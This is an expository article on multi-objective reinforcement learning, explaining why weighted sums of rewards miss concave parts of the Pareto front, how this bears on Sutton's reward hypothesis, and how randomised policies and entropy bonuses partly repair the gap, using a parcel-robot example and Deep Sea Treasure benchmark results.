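# Why a weighted sum of rewards fails when objectives conflict, and what this shows about the reward hypothesis

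## Several objectives, one reward: the basic ideas

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a numerical signal chosen by a designer. Most real tasks have several conflicting goals. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a hydroelectric reservoir, whose operators want to generate power, supply farmers with water and avoid floods. Designers commonly handle such conflicts with a weighted sum. They multiply the reward for each goal by a fixed number and add up the results, so the agent again has one quantity to maximise. Multi-objective reinforcement learning studies these tasks without merging the goals in advance. Its results bear on the reward hypothesis, the computer scientist Richard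 Sutton's claim that every goal amounts to maximising one cumulative reward.

### Decision processes, policies and returns

A robot delivers parcels in an office building, and its owner wants it to work fast and save battery. The standard model for such a task is the Markov decision process. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2013) defines it by six parts: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function, a probability distribution over starting states, and a discount factor. The robot's state is its position and whether it still carries the parcel, and an action is a move or the handing over of the parcel. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there. A Markov reward likewise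 depends only on the current state and action.

A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, possibly at random. The return of a run is the sum of the rewards the agent collects, with a reward that arrives t steps after the start multiplied by γᵗ. The discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1, so later rewards count less. The same policy can earn different returns on different runs because a door may be shut or a wheel may slip, so we usually measure a policy π by its expected return J(π), the probability-weighted average of its possible returns.

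The robot has two goals, so it receives a vector reward at each step, with one number for each objective. The work reward is 10 on the step when the robot hands over the parcel and 0 on every other step. The battery reward on each step is minus the number of units of charge used. Slowness needs no separate penalty, because discounting with γ = 0.9 already makes a late delivery worth less than an early one.

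Suppose the robot can take a steep ramp, a flat corridor or a carpeted hall, and that all three routes are deterministic. The ramp takes three steps and uses two units of charge per step. The robot makes the delivery on the third step, so the work return is 0.9² × 10 = 8.1. The battery return is −2 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81) = −5.42.

| Route | Steps | Charge per step | Work return | Battery return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
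| Ramp | 3 | 2 | 8.10 | −5.42 |
| Corridor | 5 | 1 | 6.56 | −4.10 |
| Carpeted hall | 5 | 2 | 6.56 | −8.19 |

### The weighted sum

A weighted sum, or linear scalarisation, gives each objective i a fixed weight wᵢ and scores a policy π as w₁J₁(π) + w₂J₂(π), or w · J(π) for short. Roijers and colleagues take the weights to be positive and to add up to 1. With equal weights the ramp scores 1.34 and the corridor 1.23, so the robot should take the ramp.

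There are two places where a designer could apply the weights: to the expected returns at the end, or to the rewards at every step. For a weighted sum the two come to the same thing. Writing rₜ for the vector reward at step t,

w · J(π) = w · E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

= E[(w · r₀) + γ(w · r₁) + γ²(w · r₂) + …].

The derivation uses only the fact that averages and sums are linear, so a constant factor can move inside both. On the ramp, equal weights turn the three vector rewards into −1, −1 and 4, and their discounted sum, −1 − 0.9 + 0.81 × 4, is again 1.34.

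This identity explains much of the method's popularity. Once the designer has weighted the rewards, the problem is an ordinary decision process with one reward and an additive return, and Roijers and colleagues point out that the standard algorithms depend on that additivity. Most other rules for combining goals don't preserve it. Suppose a rule scores a policy by the smaller of its two returns, and a run has two undiscounted steps with rewards (0, 3) and (3, 0). The returns are (3, 3), so the rule gives 3. Applied to each step separately, it gives 0 both times, for a total of 0.

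For some tasks, the weights are already known. Roijers and colleagues describe a mining company that digs up several minerals, each with a market price per kilo. The prices are the weights, and the weighted sum is the company's revenue. Designers usually have no such prices. Hayes and colleagues describe how designers then guess some rewards and penalties, train the agent, look at how it behaves, and adjust the numbers until the behaviour is acceptable. They call this process semi-blind, partly because outcomes do not change in proportion to the weights, so doubling the reward for power output does not double the power.

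In the robot example, raising the weight on work from 0.5 to 0.9 does not change the robot's route, because the ramp is already the best one. Lowering the weight from 0.5 to 0.45 moves the robot to the corridor and cuts its discounted battery use by about a quarter. The switch happens at a weight of roughly 0.46, a value the owner would have had no reason to expect from the goals alone.

Hayes and colleagues also compare two studies of a wet clutch, in which a controller must move a piston so that the clutch engages quickly and smoothly. The first, from 2012, used a single scalar reward and got acceptable results. The second, from 2013, tried several rules for trading off the two aims and found some policies better than the earlier ones. The comparison is a reason not to stop at the first acceptable reward, but it doesn't show whether a better-chosen weighted sum would have done just as well.

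Researchers still use weighted sums. *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adopts the weighted sum as the common choice in the field. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that many recent methods that look different, including some that use constraints or populations of policies, still have a weighted sum as their core optimisation step.

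### Where a policy spends its time

The expected return can also take a form without any sum over time steps, and most of the proofs about what rewards can express rely on it. The occupancy measure of a policy, η, lists for every pair of state and action how often the policy visits that pair, with later visits discounted:

η(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ · P(the agent is in state s and takes action a at step t).

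On the ramp route the robot passes through three pairs, one per step, with entries 1, 0.9 and 0.81. After the delivery it waits forever without penalty, which gives the waiting pair an entry of 7.29. The entries add up to 10, which is 1/(1 − γ). Some papers, such as *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025), rescale the entries to add up to 1, which makes the occupancy measure a probability distribution.

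To get the expected return, multiply each entry by the reward for its pair and add up. For the battery that is −2 × 1 − 2 × 0.9 − 2 × 0.81 + 0 × 7.29 = −5.42, as before. In general, if R is the list of rewards for all pairs of state and action,

J(π) = R · η.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses this identity to treat reinforcement learning as geometry. In a finite decision process, the occupancy measures of all policies form a convex polytope, a flat-sided solid in many dimensions, and every Markov reward is a direction in that space. The best policy is the one whose point lies furthest along that direction. For every state a policy visits, its choices can be recovered from its occupancy measure, because dividing an action's entry by the total for the state gives the probability that the policy chooses that action.

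With two objectives there are two lists of rewards, R₁ and R₂, but each policy still has only one occupancy measure, η. The expected returns are J₁ = R₁ · η and J₂ = R₂ · η, and their weighted sum is (w₁R₁ + w₂R₂) · η. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore earn the same expected return under every Markov reward, so a designer who prefers one of them can't express that preference with such a reward.

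### Comparing policies without weights

Some policies can be compared without weights. One policy Pareto-dominates another if its expected return is at least as high on every objective and strictly higher on at least one. The ramp dominates the carpeted hall because it is better on both objectives. The corridor also dominates the hall, since it delivers just as quickly and uses half the charge. Neither the ramp nor the corridor dominates the other, because the ramp is faster and the corridor uses less charge.

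The Pareto front is the set of return vectors of policies that no available policy dominates. (Roijers and colleagues use the name for the policies themselves.) If the three routes are the only options, the front consists of (8.10, −5.42) and (6.56, −4.10). Finding the front is the general aim of the field, according to *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. This aim makes sense because anyone who always prefers to improve one objective when the others get no worse can discard the dominated policies without first deciding how much battery charge a minute is worth.

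If one policy dominates another, meaning it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one, any weighted sum with positive weights gives it a higher score. The policy with the highest score is therefore always on the Pareto front. It does not follow that every policy on the front scores highest for some choice of weights.

### The reward hypothesis

Sutton's 2004 hypothesis concerns "all of what we mean by goals and purposes". It holds that these can be "well thought of" as maximising the expected total of a scalar signal that the agent receives over time. That signal is the reward, and "scalar" means that it is a single number rather than a vector.

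The hypothesis is compatible with people and machines having several goals at once. Roijers and colleagues take it to imply that a designer can always convert a task with several goals into one with a single reward, in two steps. The designer first chooses a rule that turns the vector of expected returns into one number, then finds a reward whose ordinary expected return equals that number for every policy. The two-line derivation above shows that such a reward always exists when the rule is a weighted sum, but it may not exist for other rules.

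In *Reward is Enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton proposed that intelligence and its various abilities serve the maximisation of reward. *Scalar reward is not enough*, a 2021 reply by Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, quotes their remark on conflicting goals that "a scalar reward signal can represent weighted combinations of objectives". The remark is correct, and Vamplew and colleagues accept it, but they argue that weighted combinations do not cover all the trade-offs an agent may need to make.

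The two groups also disagree about which problem is more general. Silver and colleagues regard multi-objective learning as a special case, to which a solution for scalar reward would carry over. Vamplew and colleagues answer that a scalar is just a vector with one entry, so the vector problem must be more general. The dispute depends on the second conversion step, not on the number of entries. Studying only scalar problems leaves something out if some vector problems cannot be converted into scalar ones, but not otherwise.

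*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) seems right to distinguish Sutton's original 2004 hypothesis from the 2021 one. Sutton's hypothesis is about which goals a reward can express, while the later one is about what gives rise to intelligence. The later hypothesis could be true even if some goals cannot be expressed as a scalar reward.

### Three things "a reward expresses a goal" can mean

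Whether a reward can express a given goal depends on what counts as expressing it, and the literature uses at least three standards.

The weakest standard requires only that the reward make one wanted policy optimal. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, show that a Markov reward meeting this standard always exists if the policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state. The reward is 0 whenever the agent does what the policy prescribes and −1 otherwise. A designer who can write this reward must already know the policy, which leaves little for the agent to work out. The reward also need not be a weighted sum of the original objectives, since its values may have nothing to do with speed or battery. So a policy that no weights select may still be optimal under some other reward, and a proof that weighted sums fail does not by itself show that all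 scalar rewards fail.

A second standard starts from a set of acceptable policies. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) defines two versions of it. In the strict version, all the acceptable policies, and only those, have the highest expected return. In the looser version, their returns may differ, as long as each is higher than that of every unacceptable policy. Suppose the robot's owner would accept the ramp or the corridor but not the carpeted hall. Any positive weights satisfy the looser version, because the ramp and the corridor both dominate the hall. The strict version requires the ramp and the corridor to tie, which happens only at a work weight of about 0.46.

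The most demanding standard is that the reward ranks all policies correctly, even the bad ones. Suppose that a discounted battery cost above 5 leaves the robot stranded. Its owner then considers the corridor the only good route and the ramp and the hall equally useless. Weights of 0.4 on work and 0.6 on battery make the corridor optimal, but they still order the policies incorrectly because they place the ramp well above the hall. All positive weights rank the ramp above the hall, since the ramp dominates it.

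Skalse and Abate prefer this third standard because training in a complex environment seldom finds the best policy, so the result depends on how the reward ranks the suboptimal ones. Abel and colleagues make a similar point with a small grid world that contains a goal square and a fire. If the task specifies only the best policy, then walking into the fire and standing still at the start are both just "not optimal", although no designer would be indifferent between them. This matters less where training can reliably reach the optimum, as in small problems.

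Whether a suitable reward exists depends on which of the three standards it must meet. For a single policy of the kind described, one always exists. For sets of acceptable policies and for policy orderings, Abel and colleagues prove that no Markov reward works in some environments and tasks. The geometry of occupancy measures illustrates how much harder it is to match a full ranking. Karwowski and colleagues show that two rewards rank all policies identically exactly when they point in the same direction, ignoring components that cannot affect any comparison between policies. A ranking therefore fixes the reward almost completely, whereas many different rewards can share a single optimal policy. For example, any work weight above 0.46 sends the robot up the ramp.

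Sutton's phrase "well thought of" does not specify a standard. Bowling and colleagues use a demanding standard in their formal version, where a reward must rank one policy above another exactly when the goal does. Under that reading, the hypothesis is a substantial claim whose truth depends on assumptions about preferences. Under the weakest reading, and for deterministic policies that look only at the current state, the list of 0s and −1s would be enough to establish the hypothesis.

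## Trade-offs that no choice of weights selects

Some policies on the Pareto front never have the highest weighted sum, whatever the weights. Suppose the parcel robot has three modes with the following expected returns, where the first number is performance and the second is the battery charge left at the end of the day:

- Fast: (10, 0)
- Slow: (0, 10)
- Balanced: (4, 4)

None of the modes dominates another, since Balanced saves more charge than Fast and delivers more than Slow. The owner might well prefer Balanced, because Fast leaves the battery flat and Slow delivers nothing. A rule that scores each mode by the smaller of its two returns gives Balanced 4 and the other two 0.

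Let w be the weight on performance and 1 − w the weight on battery. Fast scores 10w, Slow scores 10(1 − w), and Balanced scores 4w + 4(1 − w) = 4. Fast scores at least 5 when w is at least 0.5, and Slow scores more than 5 otherwise, so Balanced always scores at least one point less than the better of the two.

This happens because a weighted sum trades one objective for the other at a fixed rate. Switching from Fast to Balanced loses 6 units of performance and gains 4 of battery, which raises the sum only if a unit of battery is worth more than 1.5 units of performance. Switching from Slow to Balanced loses 6 units of battery and gains 4 of performance, which raises the sum only if a unit of battery is worth less than two-thirds of a unit of performance. No single rate meets both conditions. The owner's rate probably isn't constant, since a little charge matters much more when the battery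 is empty than when it is half full.

At w = 0.4 the robot chooses Slow, at w = 0.6 it chooses Fast, and at w = 0.5 the two tie. An owner who tunes the weights by trial and error and sees only the first two results could easily conclude, wrongly, that the right weight lies between 0.4 and 0.6.

Roijers and colleagues describe a similar case in mining. One site yields only the first mineral, another yields only the second, and a third yields both but in smaller amounts. The owner prefers the third site because it lets the company serve clients with different interests. If the third site's yields are low enough, no pair of mineral prices makes it the most profitable, so the owner can't be choosing by a weighted sum.

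### Moving the middle option

If Balanced earned (6, 6) instead of (4, 4), it would score 6 at every weight. It would beat Fast when 10w < 6 and Slow when 10(1 − w) < 6, so it would win for every w between 0.4 and 0.6.

| Weight on performance | Fast | Slow | Balanced at (4, 4) | Balanced at (6, 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 3.0 | 7.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.45 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.50 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
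| 0.70 | 7.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 |

At (5, 5), Balanced would tie with both other modes at w = 0.5 and lose to one of them at every other weight. More generally, a middle mode wins outright for some weight exactly when its two returns add up to more than 10. A mode at (9, 0.9) therefore never wins, even though it has 90% of Fast's performance and keeps a small reserve of charge.

### Pushing a line against the options

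To see the general argument, plot each option as a point, with performance on the horizontal axis and battery on the vertical axis. For a given w, all points with the same score s lie on the straight line

w × performance + (1 − w) × battery = s.

Increasing s moves the line up and to the right without tilting it. The winner is the last option the line touches as s increases. At w = 0.5, the line passes Balanced at s = 4 and reaches Fast and Slow together at s = 5. A different w tilts the line, so that it touches only Fast or only Slow last. With three objectives the line becomes a plane, and with more it becomes a hyperplane, the higher-dimensional equivalent.

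Now imagine a rubber band stretched around all the points. The band and everything inside it form the convex hull. A straight line that moves outward always leaves the hull at its edge, so a weighted sum can't select a point in the interior. (Roijers and colleagues use "convex hull" more narrowly, for the policies that are optimal under some weights.)

The algebra is short. Suppose that some mix of options p and q, with a share λ of p and 1 − λ of q, is better than option b on every objective. Then for any weights that are not negative and not all zero,

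w · b < λ(w · p) + (1 − λ)(w · q) ≤ the larger of w · p and w · q.

The second step holds because an average is never larger than the largest number in it. A half-and-half mix of Fast and Slow gives the robot (5, 5), its average reward if it chooses between them by coin toss. This beats (4, 4) on both objectives. Conversely, if no mix of the available options beats b on every objective, then by the separating hyperplane theorem some non-negative weights make b win or tie.

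A region of the Pareto front is concave if it sags below the straight line between two other points on the front. No choice of weights selects a point in such a region. A front that bulges outward along its whole length is convex, and weighted sums can reach all of it. Das and Dennis (1997), in *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives*, already described the restriction to convex fronts as well known and gave a geometrical argument for it.

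### A test on a concave front

Researchers often test multi-objective algorithms on Deep Sea Treasure, a problem that Vamplew and colleagues introduced in 2011. A submarine starts in the top-left corner of a grid and moves one square at a time. Each move takes one unit of time, and the run ends when the submarine reaches one of ten treasures. More distant treasures are worth more.

Cassimon, Eyckerman and colleagues (2021), in *A Review of the Deep Sea Treasure Problem*, count only 60 squares that the submarine can reach. They also note that the treasure values differ between papers, and that one group changed them to make the front convex. The software library MO-Gymnasium uses a convex map by default and offers the concave one as an option, according to its *Deep-Sea-Treasure* page. A result on Deep Sea Treasure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which map was used.

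On the concave map, with a discount factor of 0.9, the shortest routes to the ten treasures have these returns:

| Treasure value | Steps | Treasure return | Time return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.62 | −2.71 |
| 3 | 5 | 1.97 | −4.10 |
| 5 | 7 | 2.66 | −5.22 |
| 8 | 8 | 3.83 | −5.70 |
| 16 | 9 | 6.89 | −6.13 |
| 24 | 13 | 6.78 | −7.46 |
| 50 | 14 | 12.71 | −7.71 |
| 74 | 17 | 13.71 | −8.33 |
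| 124 | 19 | 18.61 | −8.65 |

A straight line from the first row to the last passes above all the rows in between. At a treasure return of 12.71, for example, the line has a time return of −6.09, while the submarine's is −7.71. Maximizing a weighted sum should therefore select only the nearest or farthest treasure, switching between them at a weight of about 0.30 on treasure.

Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, tested three algorithms on the concave map. Two are versions of multi-objective Q-learning, which stores an estimated return on each objective for every action in every state, then combines these estimates into a single score. One version uses a weighted sum, and the other uses Chebyshev scalarisation, which scores an option by its largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point. They trained each version at 11 weight settings, from 0 to 1 in steps of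 0.1. The third algorithm, Pareto Q-learning, needs no weights because it keeps track of many non-dominated solutions in a single run.

Training lasted 400,000 steps, and the results are averages over ten random seeds:

| Measure | Weighted sum | Chebyshev | Pareto Q-learning | True front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions found | 2 | 3 | 9 | 10 |
| Hypervolume | 777.66 | 779.28 | 801.82 | 801.84 |
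| Sparsity | 343.79 | 259.81 | 10.02 | 8.76 |
| Inverted generational distance | 4.12 | 3.61 | 0.14 | 0 |

Sparsity measures how far apart neighbouring solutions are, and inverted generational distance measures how far the true front is from the solutions found. Lower values are better for inverted generational distance, and generally for sparsity too.

The weighted sum found only the nearest and the farthest treasure. Shah and Jeewa suggest that scalarisation may be biased towards certain regions of the solution space, but the geometry is enough to explain the weighted sum's result, and a finer grid of weights would not have helped. Van Moffaert, Drugan and Nowé had already found the same two solutions in a similar test in *Scalarized Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2013). Seven of their 11 weight settings led to one treasure and four to the other, which is exactly the split that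 a switch at 0.30 implies.

The poor result for Chebyshev scalarisation is harder to explain. Van Moffaert and colleagues found eight of the ten solutions with it, while Shah and Jeewa found three. The two groups may have counted differently. Van Moffaert and colleagues report six solutions from a single weight setting, which suggests that they included policies the agent followed only during training. Shah and Jeewa tested the learned policies every 1,000 steps and observed that agents with either scoring rule often lost solutions they had found earlier, a learning problem that the shape of the front does not explain.

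Pareto Q-learning missed only the treasure worth 24, which shouldn't count as a failure. With discounting, the treasure worth 16 is better on both objectives, as the table of returns shows. So the front has only nine solutions, and Pareto Q-learning found them all.

### Why the hypervolumes look alike

The weighted sum found two solutions and still reached 97% of the true hypervolume. With two objectives, each solution covers the rectangle between itself and a reference point that the researcher chooses. The hypervolume is the total area covered, counting overlaps once.

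Shah and Jeewa set the reference point at a treasure return of 0 and a time return of −50. The farthest treasure alone covers a rectangle 18.61 wide and 41.35 high, an area of about 770, or 96% of the total. The nearest treasure adds about 8, and the seven other solutions on the front together add about 25. With this discount factor the time return cannot fall below −10, so every solution's rectangle is at least 40 high.

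If the reference point were at a time return of −10 instead, the same two solutions would cover only 57% of the total. Van Moffaert and colleagues used undiscounted returns and put their reference point at 25 steps. The two extreme solutions then cover 762 of the full front's 1,155, or about 66%. A hypervolume is hard to interpret without knowing the reference point and the number of solutions.

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *GraphAllocBench* that an agent can also score well on hypervolume if it gets close to the front only some of the time. They therefore also measure the share of an agent's solutions that none of its other solutions dominates.

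### Many weights, few distinct solutions

Shah and Jeewa's second test used Four-Room, in which an agent collects three kinds of shapes, each a separate objective, on the way to a goal. The true front is unknown. They ran 64 weight settings with 800,000 training steps. This time the weighted sum did better than Chebyshev scalarisation, with a hypervolume of 71.38 against 49. They report 12 solutions for the weighted sum and 9 for Chebyshev in their results table, but 14 and 11 in their text.

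The Four-Room results show that a weighted sum can be the better choice on some fronts. They don't show how many solutions either method missed, because the true front was not known and Pareto Q-learning could not handle that many states. But at least 50 of the 64 weighted-sum settings produced a duplicate solution or nothing useful.

Duplicates and gaps also occur on convex fronts, where every solution is within reach. Suppose the robot has a continuous speed control, and its battery drain grows with the square of its performance. At performance x, the charge left is 10 − x²/10. Setting the derivative of the weighted sum to zero gives the best performance for each weight:

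x = 5w / (1 − w), up to the maximum of 10.

| Weight on performance | Best performance |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.56 |
| 0.2 | 1.25 |
| 0.3 | 2.14 |
| 0.4 | 3.33 |
| 0.5 | 5.00 |
| 0.6 | 7.50 |
| 0.7 to 1 | 10 |

Four of the 11 weights give the same solution. The first 0.1 increase in the weight moves the robot's returns about 0.6 units on the plot, while the increase from 0.5 to 0.6 moves them 4 units. None of the 11 weights gives a compromise between 7.5 and 10.

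Das and Dennis traced the uneven spacing to the slope of the front. At the optimal point, the score line just touches the front, so both have slope −w/(1 − w). Where the front is nearly straight, its slope barely changes, so a small change in weight moves the solution a long way. At a sharp corner, a whole range of weights gives the same solution.

*SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) corrects for this by changing how the weights are chosen. The method uses Φ(w), the fraction of the front's length that lies between the solutions for weights 0 and w. Choosing the weights at which Φ equals 0, 1/N, 2/N and so on up to 1 gives evenly spaced solutions. Φ is usually unknown, so the algorithm starts with evenly spaced weights, estimates Φ from the distances between the resulting solutions, uses that estimate to choose new weights, and repeats.

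On Deep Sea Treasure, the largest gap between neighbouring solutions was 17.16 times the smallest with even weights, and 1.45 times with SURF. On Fishwood, a task that trades fishing against collecting wood, the ratio fell from 1.75 to 1.12 while the hypervolume hardly changed. In another test, a small language model learned to write summaries, with one reward for quality and one for factual accuracy. The ratio fell from 5.89 to 2.93, but this result is much less certain because the standard deviation of the 2.93 figure was 5.35.

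SURF improves the spacing of only those solutions that the scoring rule can reach. The proofs for the weighted sum assume conditions under which each point on the front has a weight that selects it. To test SURF on two concave fronts, Jiang, Huang and Chen replaced the weighted sum with Chebyshev scalarisation.

### Changing the units changes the weights

A weight is the value of one unit of an objective, so it depends on the size of the unit. If the owner of the robot with Balanced at (6, 6) starts measuring battery charge from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 10, the modes become Fast (10, 0), Slow (0, 100) and Balanced (6, 60). At equal weights their scores are 5, 50 and 33, so the robot switches from Balanced to Slow although only the scale has changed.

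Balanced still wins for some weights, but the range has moved from 0.4–0.6 to about 0.87–0.94. The new range is about a third as wide, so a grid of weights is more likely to miss it. When Balanced is at (4, 4), no change of units can make it win, because stretching an axis keeps straight lines straight and leaves the point below the line between Fast and Slow.

Robot training often combines reward terms of very different sizes. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) warns that summing them directly can unbalance the training signal. Scaling each term to the same variance would remove the imbalance, but it would also erase the relative sizes the designer chose. The paper's method instead divides all the terms by one common factor.

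Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026) show in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* how scaling each reward separately changes the weights. If the training algorithm divides each reward by its standard deviation σ, a weight w on the scaled reward acts as a weight of w/σ on the original one. If the standard deviation is 5 for performance and 1 for battery, equal weights count a unit of battery five times as much as a unit of performance. The standard deviations change as the policy changes, so the effective weights can drift during training even if the designer keeps w fixed.

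Their own method also corrects for correlation between the rewards, which can make an effective weight negative. In a mathematics task, they gave correct answers a weight of 1.0 and correct formatting a weight of 0.3. The two rewards were almost perfectly correlated, and the correction produced weights of 2.94 for correctness and −2.01 for formatting on the scaled rewards. The formatting reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13 during training. With a negative weight, the policy with the highest weighted sum need not be on the Pareto front.

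Das and Dennis proposed an alternative method in 1998. They proved that it does not depend on the relative scales of the objectives, and that evenly spaced parameters give evenly spaced points on the front.

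## Why randomised policies repair only part of the failure

So far the robot has had to pick one mode and keep to it. If it may also choose at random, weighted sums miss much less. Tossing a fair coin each morning to choose between Fast and Slow gives an average return of (5, 5), which beats Balanced. An owner who judges policies by expected returns, not by how each day turns out, then has no reason to want Balanced, so it hardly matters that no weights select it.

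Randomising has the same effect on the concave map of Deep Sea Treasure. If a submarine heads for the farthest treasure with probability 0.665 and for the nearest one otherwise, its expected treasure return equals that of the treasure worth 50, and its expected time return is better. Some mix of the nearest and farthest treasures dominates each of the eight in between, so the submarine needs only the two treasures that the weighted sum finds.

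### Mixing policies mixes their expected returns

The robot has to remember the result of the morning coin toss all day. A stationary policy's action probabilities depend only on the current state, so a robot following one tosses a new coin at every step. Using only stationary policies doesn't lower the achievable expected return, because every policy, with or without memory, has the same occupancy measure as some stationary policy.

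Csaba Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, gives a short proof. Take any policy with occupancy measure η, and write η(s) for the total over all actions in state s. Let the stationary policy choose action a in state s with probability η(s, a)/η(s). For both policies, the discounted visits to a state satisfy

η(s) = μ(s) + γ Σ η(s′, a′) P(s | s′, a′),

where μ(s) is the probability of starting in s and the sum runs over all pairs of state and action that could lead there. For given action probabilities these linear equations have only one solution. The two policies therefore visit every state, and choose every action in it, equally often.

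A stationary policy may need a heavily biased coin to match an even mix of two policies. Suppose the robot starts at its charger and at each step either stays or leaves for good, with γ = 0.9. Always staying gives the charger 10 discounted visits, and leaving at once gives it 1. Choosing between these two policies with equal probability at the start gives 5.5 visits on average, and the robot chooses to stay on 5 of them. The matching stationary policy therefore stays with probability 5/5.5, or about 0.91. Tossing a fair coin at every step would give only about 1.8 visits.

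Expected returns are linear in the occupancy measure η, so mixing two occupancy measures mixes their expected returns in the same proportions. The achievable expected returns therefore form a convex set. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, shows that this set is a polytope and that deterministic policies reach all its corners. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) builds on the same geometry. Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, prove a similar result for long-run average costs. They also show that the policies at neighbouring corners differ in only one state, so an agent needs to randomise only in that state to reach any point on the edge between them.

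### Every point on the front is optimal for some weights

Lu, Herman and Yu (2023) used convexity to defend the weighted sum in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. They write that for more than a decade researchers had thought the expected returns of stationary policies formed an irregular shape, and had blamed weighted sums for missing parts of it. Lu and colleagues proved that the shape is convex whenever there are finitely many states and actions. They credit the underlying fact about occupancy measures to Kallenberg (1983), but their own proof works directly on policies. If a policy is not optimal for any weights, small changes to its action probabilities can move its expected returns in any direction, so the shape has no dents.

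Randomisation makes every mix of policies an available policy, so no mix can beat a Pareto-optimal policy on every objective. The separating hyperplane theorem implies that an option no mix beats on every objective has the highest weighted sum, possibly tied, for some non-negative weights. Every Pareto-optimal expected return is therefore optimal for some weights.

Grand-Clément shows that these weights can all be positive on a polytope. On a curved front, however, one may have to be zero. For example, the robot with continuous speed control stands still only when the weight on performance is exactly 0.

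The theorem assumes that all objectives share the same transition probabilities. Grand-Clément gives a counterexample in which each objective is the return in a different possible world, and the two actions swap their effects between the worlds. Choosing between the actions with a fair coin at every step gives returns of (0.67, 2.67), while a policy with memory can achieve (0.67, 3.33). Szepesvári notes that stationary policies can also fall short when a weighted sum combines returns with different discount factors. That could happen if the robot's owner discounted battery use more slowly than deliveries.

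### Optimal only in a tie

The half-and-half mixture of Fast and Slow is optimal for some weights, but no weighted sum makes it the only optimal policy. At equal weights Fast and Slow both score 5, so a mixture that uses Fast with probability p scores 5p + 5(1 − p) = 5, whatever p is. Fast, Slow and every mixture of the two are therefore all optimal. At any other weights, either Fast or Slow scores higher than every mixture.

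Lu and colleagues use a small example with two states and two actions. In the first state the actions give rewards of (1, 5) and (5, 1), and in the second they give (10, 1) and (5, 2). Whatever the agent does, it is equally likely to be in either state at the next step. If the agent starts in the first state and γ = 0.5, the four deterministic policies have expected returns of (4, 8.5), (6.5, 8), (12.5, 2) and (10, 2.5). The last lies below the line between (6.5, 8) and (12.5, 2), so the front consists of two straight edges that meet at (6.5, 8).

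| Weight on the first objective | Optimal expected returns |
|---|---|
| Below 1/6 | (4, 8.5) |
| Exactly 1/6 | Every point from (4, 8.5) to (6.5, 8) |
| Between 1/6 and 1/2 | (6.5, 8) |
| Exactly 1/2 | Every point from (6.5, 8) to (12.5, 2) |
| Above 1/2 | (12.5, 2) |

Almost all weights select a corner of the front, even though almost all of its points lie on the edges between corners. The same is true with three objectives, except that the points lie on flat faces instead of edges.

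A different Markov reward would not help. Under any Markov reward, the expected return is linear in the occupancy measure, so a mixture of policies never has a higher expected return than the best policy in it. Skalse and Abate's reward of 0s and −1s can make a chosen policy optimal only because that policy is deterministic.

An owner who values performance and battery at a fixed rate can ignore the tie, since all the tied policies are equally good to them. The tie matters to an owner who scores policies by the smaller of the two expected returns, because the half-and-half mixture gets 5 while Fast and Slow each get 0. Luo and Pappas point out that the optimum of a non-linear rule may lie inside a face, whereas a weighted sum always has an optimum at a corner.

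In practice, learning algorithms rarely find the points between corners. Lu and colleagues give two reasons. Most algorithms favour deterministic policies, because a problem with a single reward always has a deterministic optimum. The weights must also produce an exact tie, and a tiny error in them or in the estimated returns makes the algorithm choose a corner. Even with the exact weights, an algorithm would return an arbitrary point on the edge. When Lu and colleagues ran MOQ, an earlier weighted-sum algorithm, on the two-state example, its estimates fluctuated between corners.

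### Breaking the tie with an entropy bonus

Lu and colleagues' algorithm, CAPQL, breaks ties by adding a bonus for randomness to the reward for every objective. The bonus is α times the entropy of the policy's action probabilities in the current state. Entropy is 0 when the agent is certain to take one action and highest when all actions are equally likely. The bonus bends the flat edges of the front outwards. Lu and colleagues prove that each set of positive weights then has exactly one optimal point, that this point moves smoothly as the weights change, and that every point on the bent front is optimal for some weights.

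The robot's choice between Fast and Slow shows how this works. If w is the weight on performance and p the probability of Fast, CAPQL's objective is

10wp + 10(1 − w)(1 − p) + α[−p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)].

Setting the derivative to zero gives p = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(2w − 1)/α)).

| Weight on performance | p with no bonus | p with α = 0.1 | p with α = 1 | p with α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
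| 0.50 | Any | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.55 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| 0.60 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.73 |

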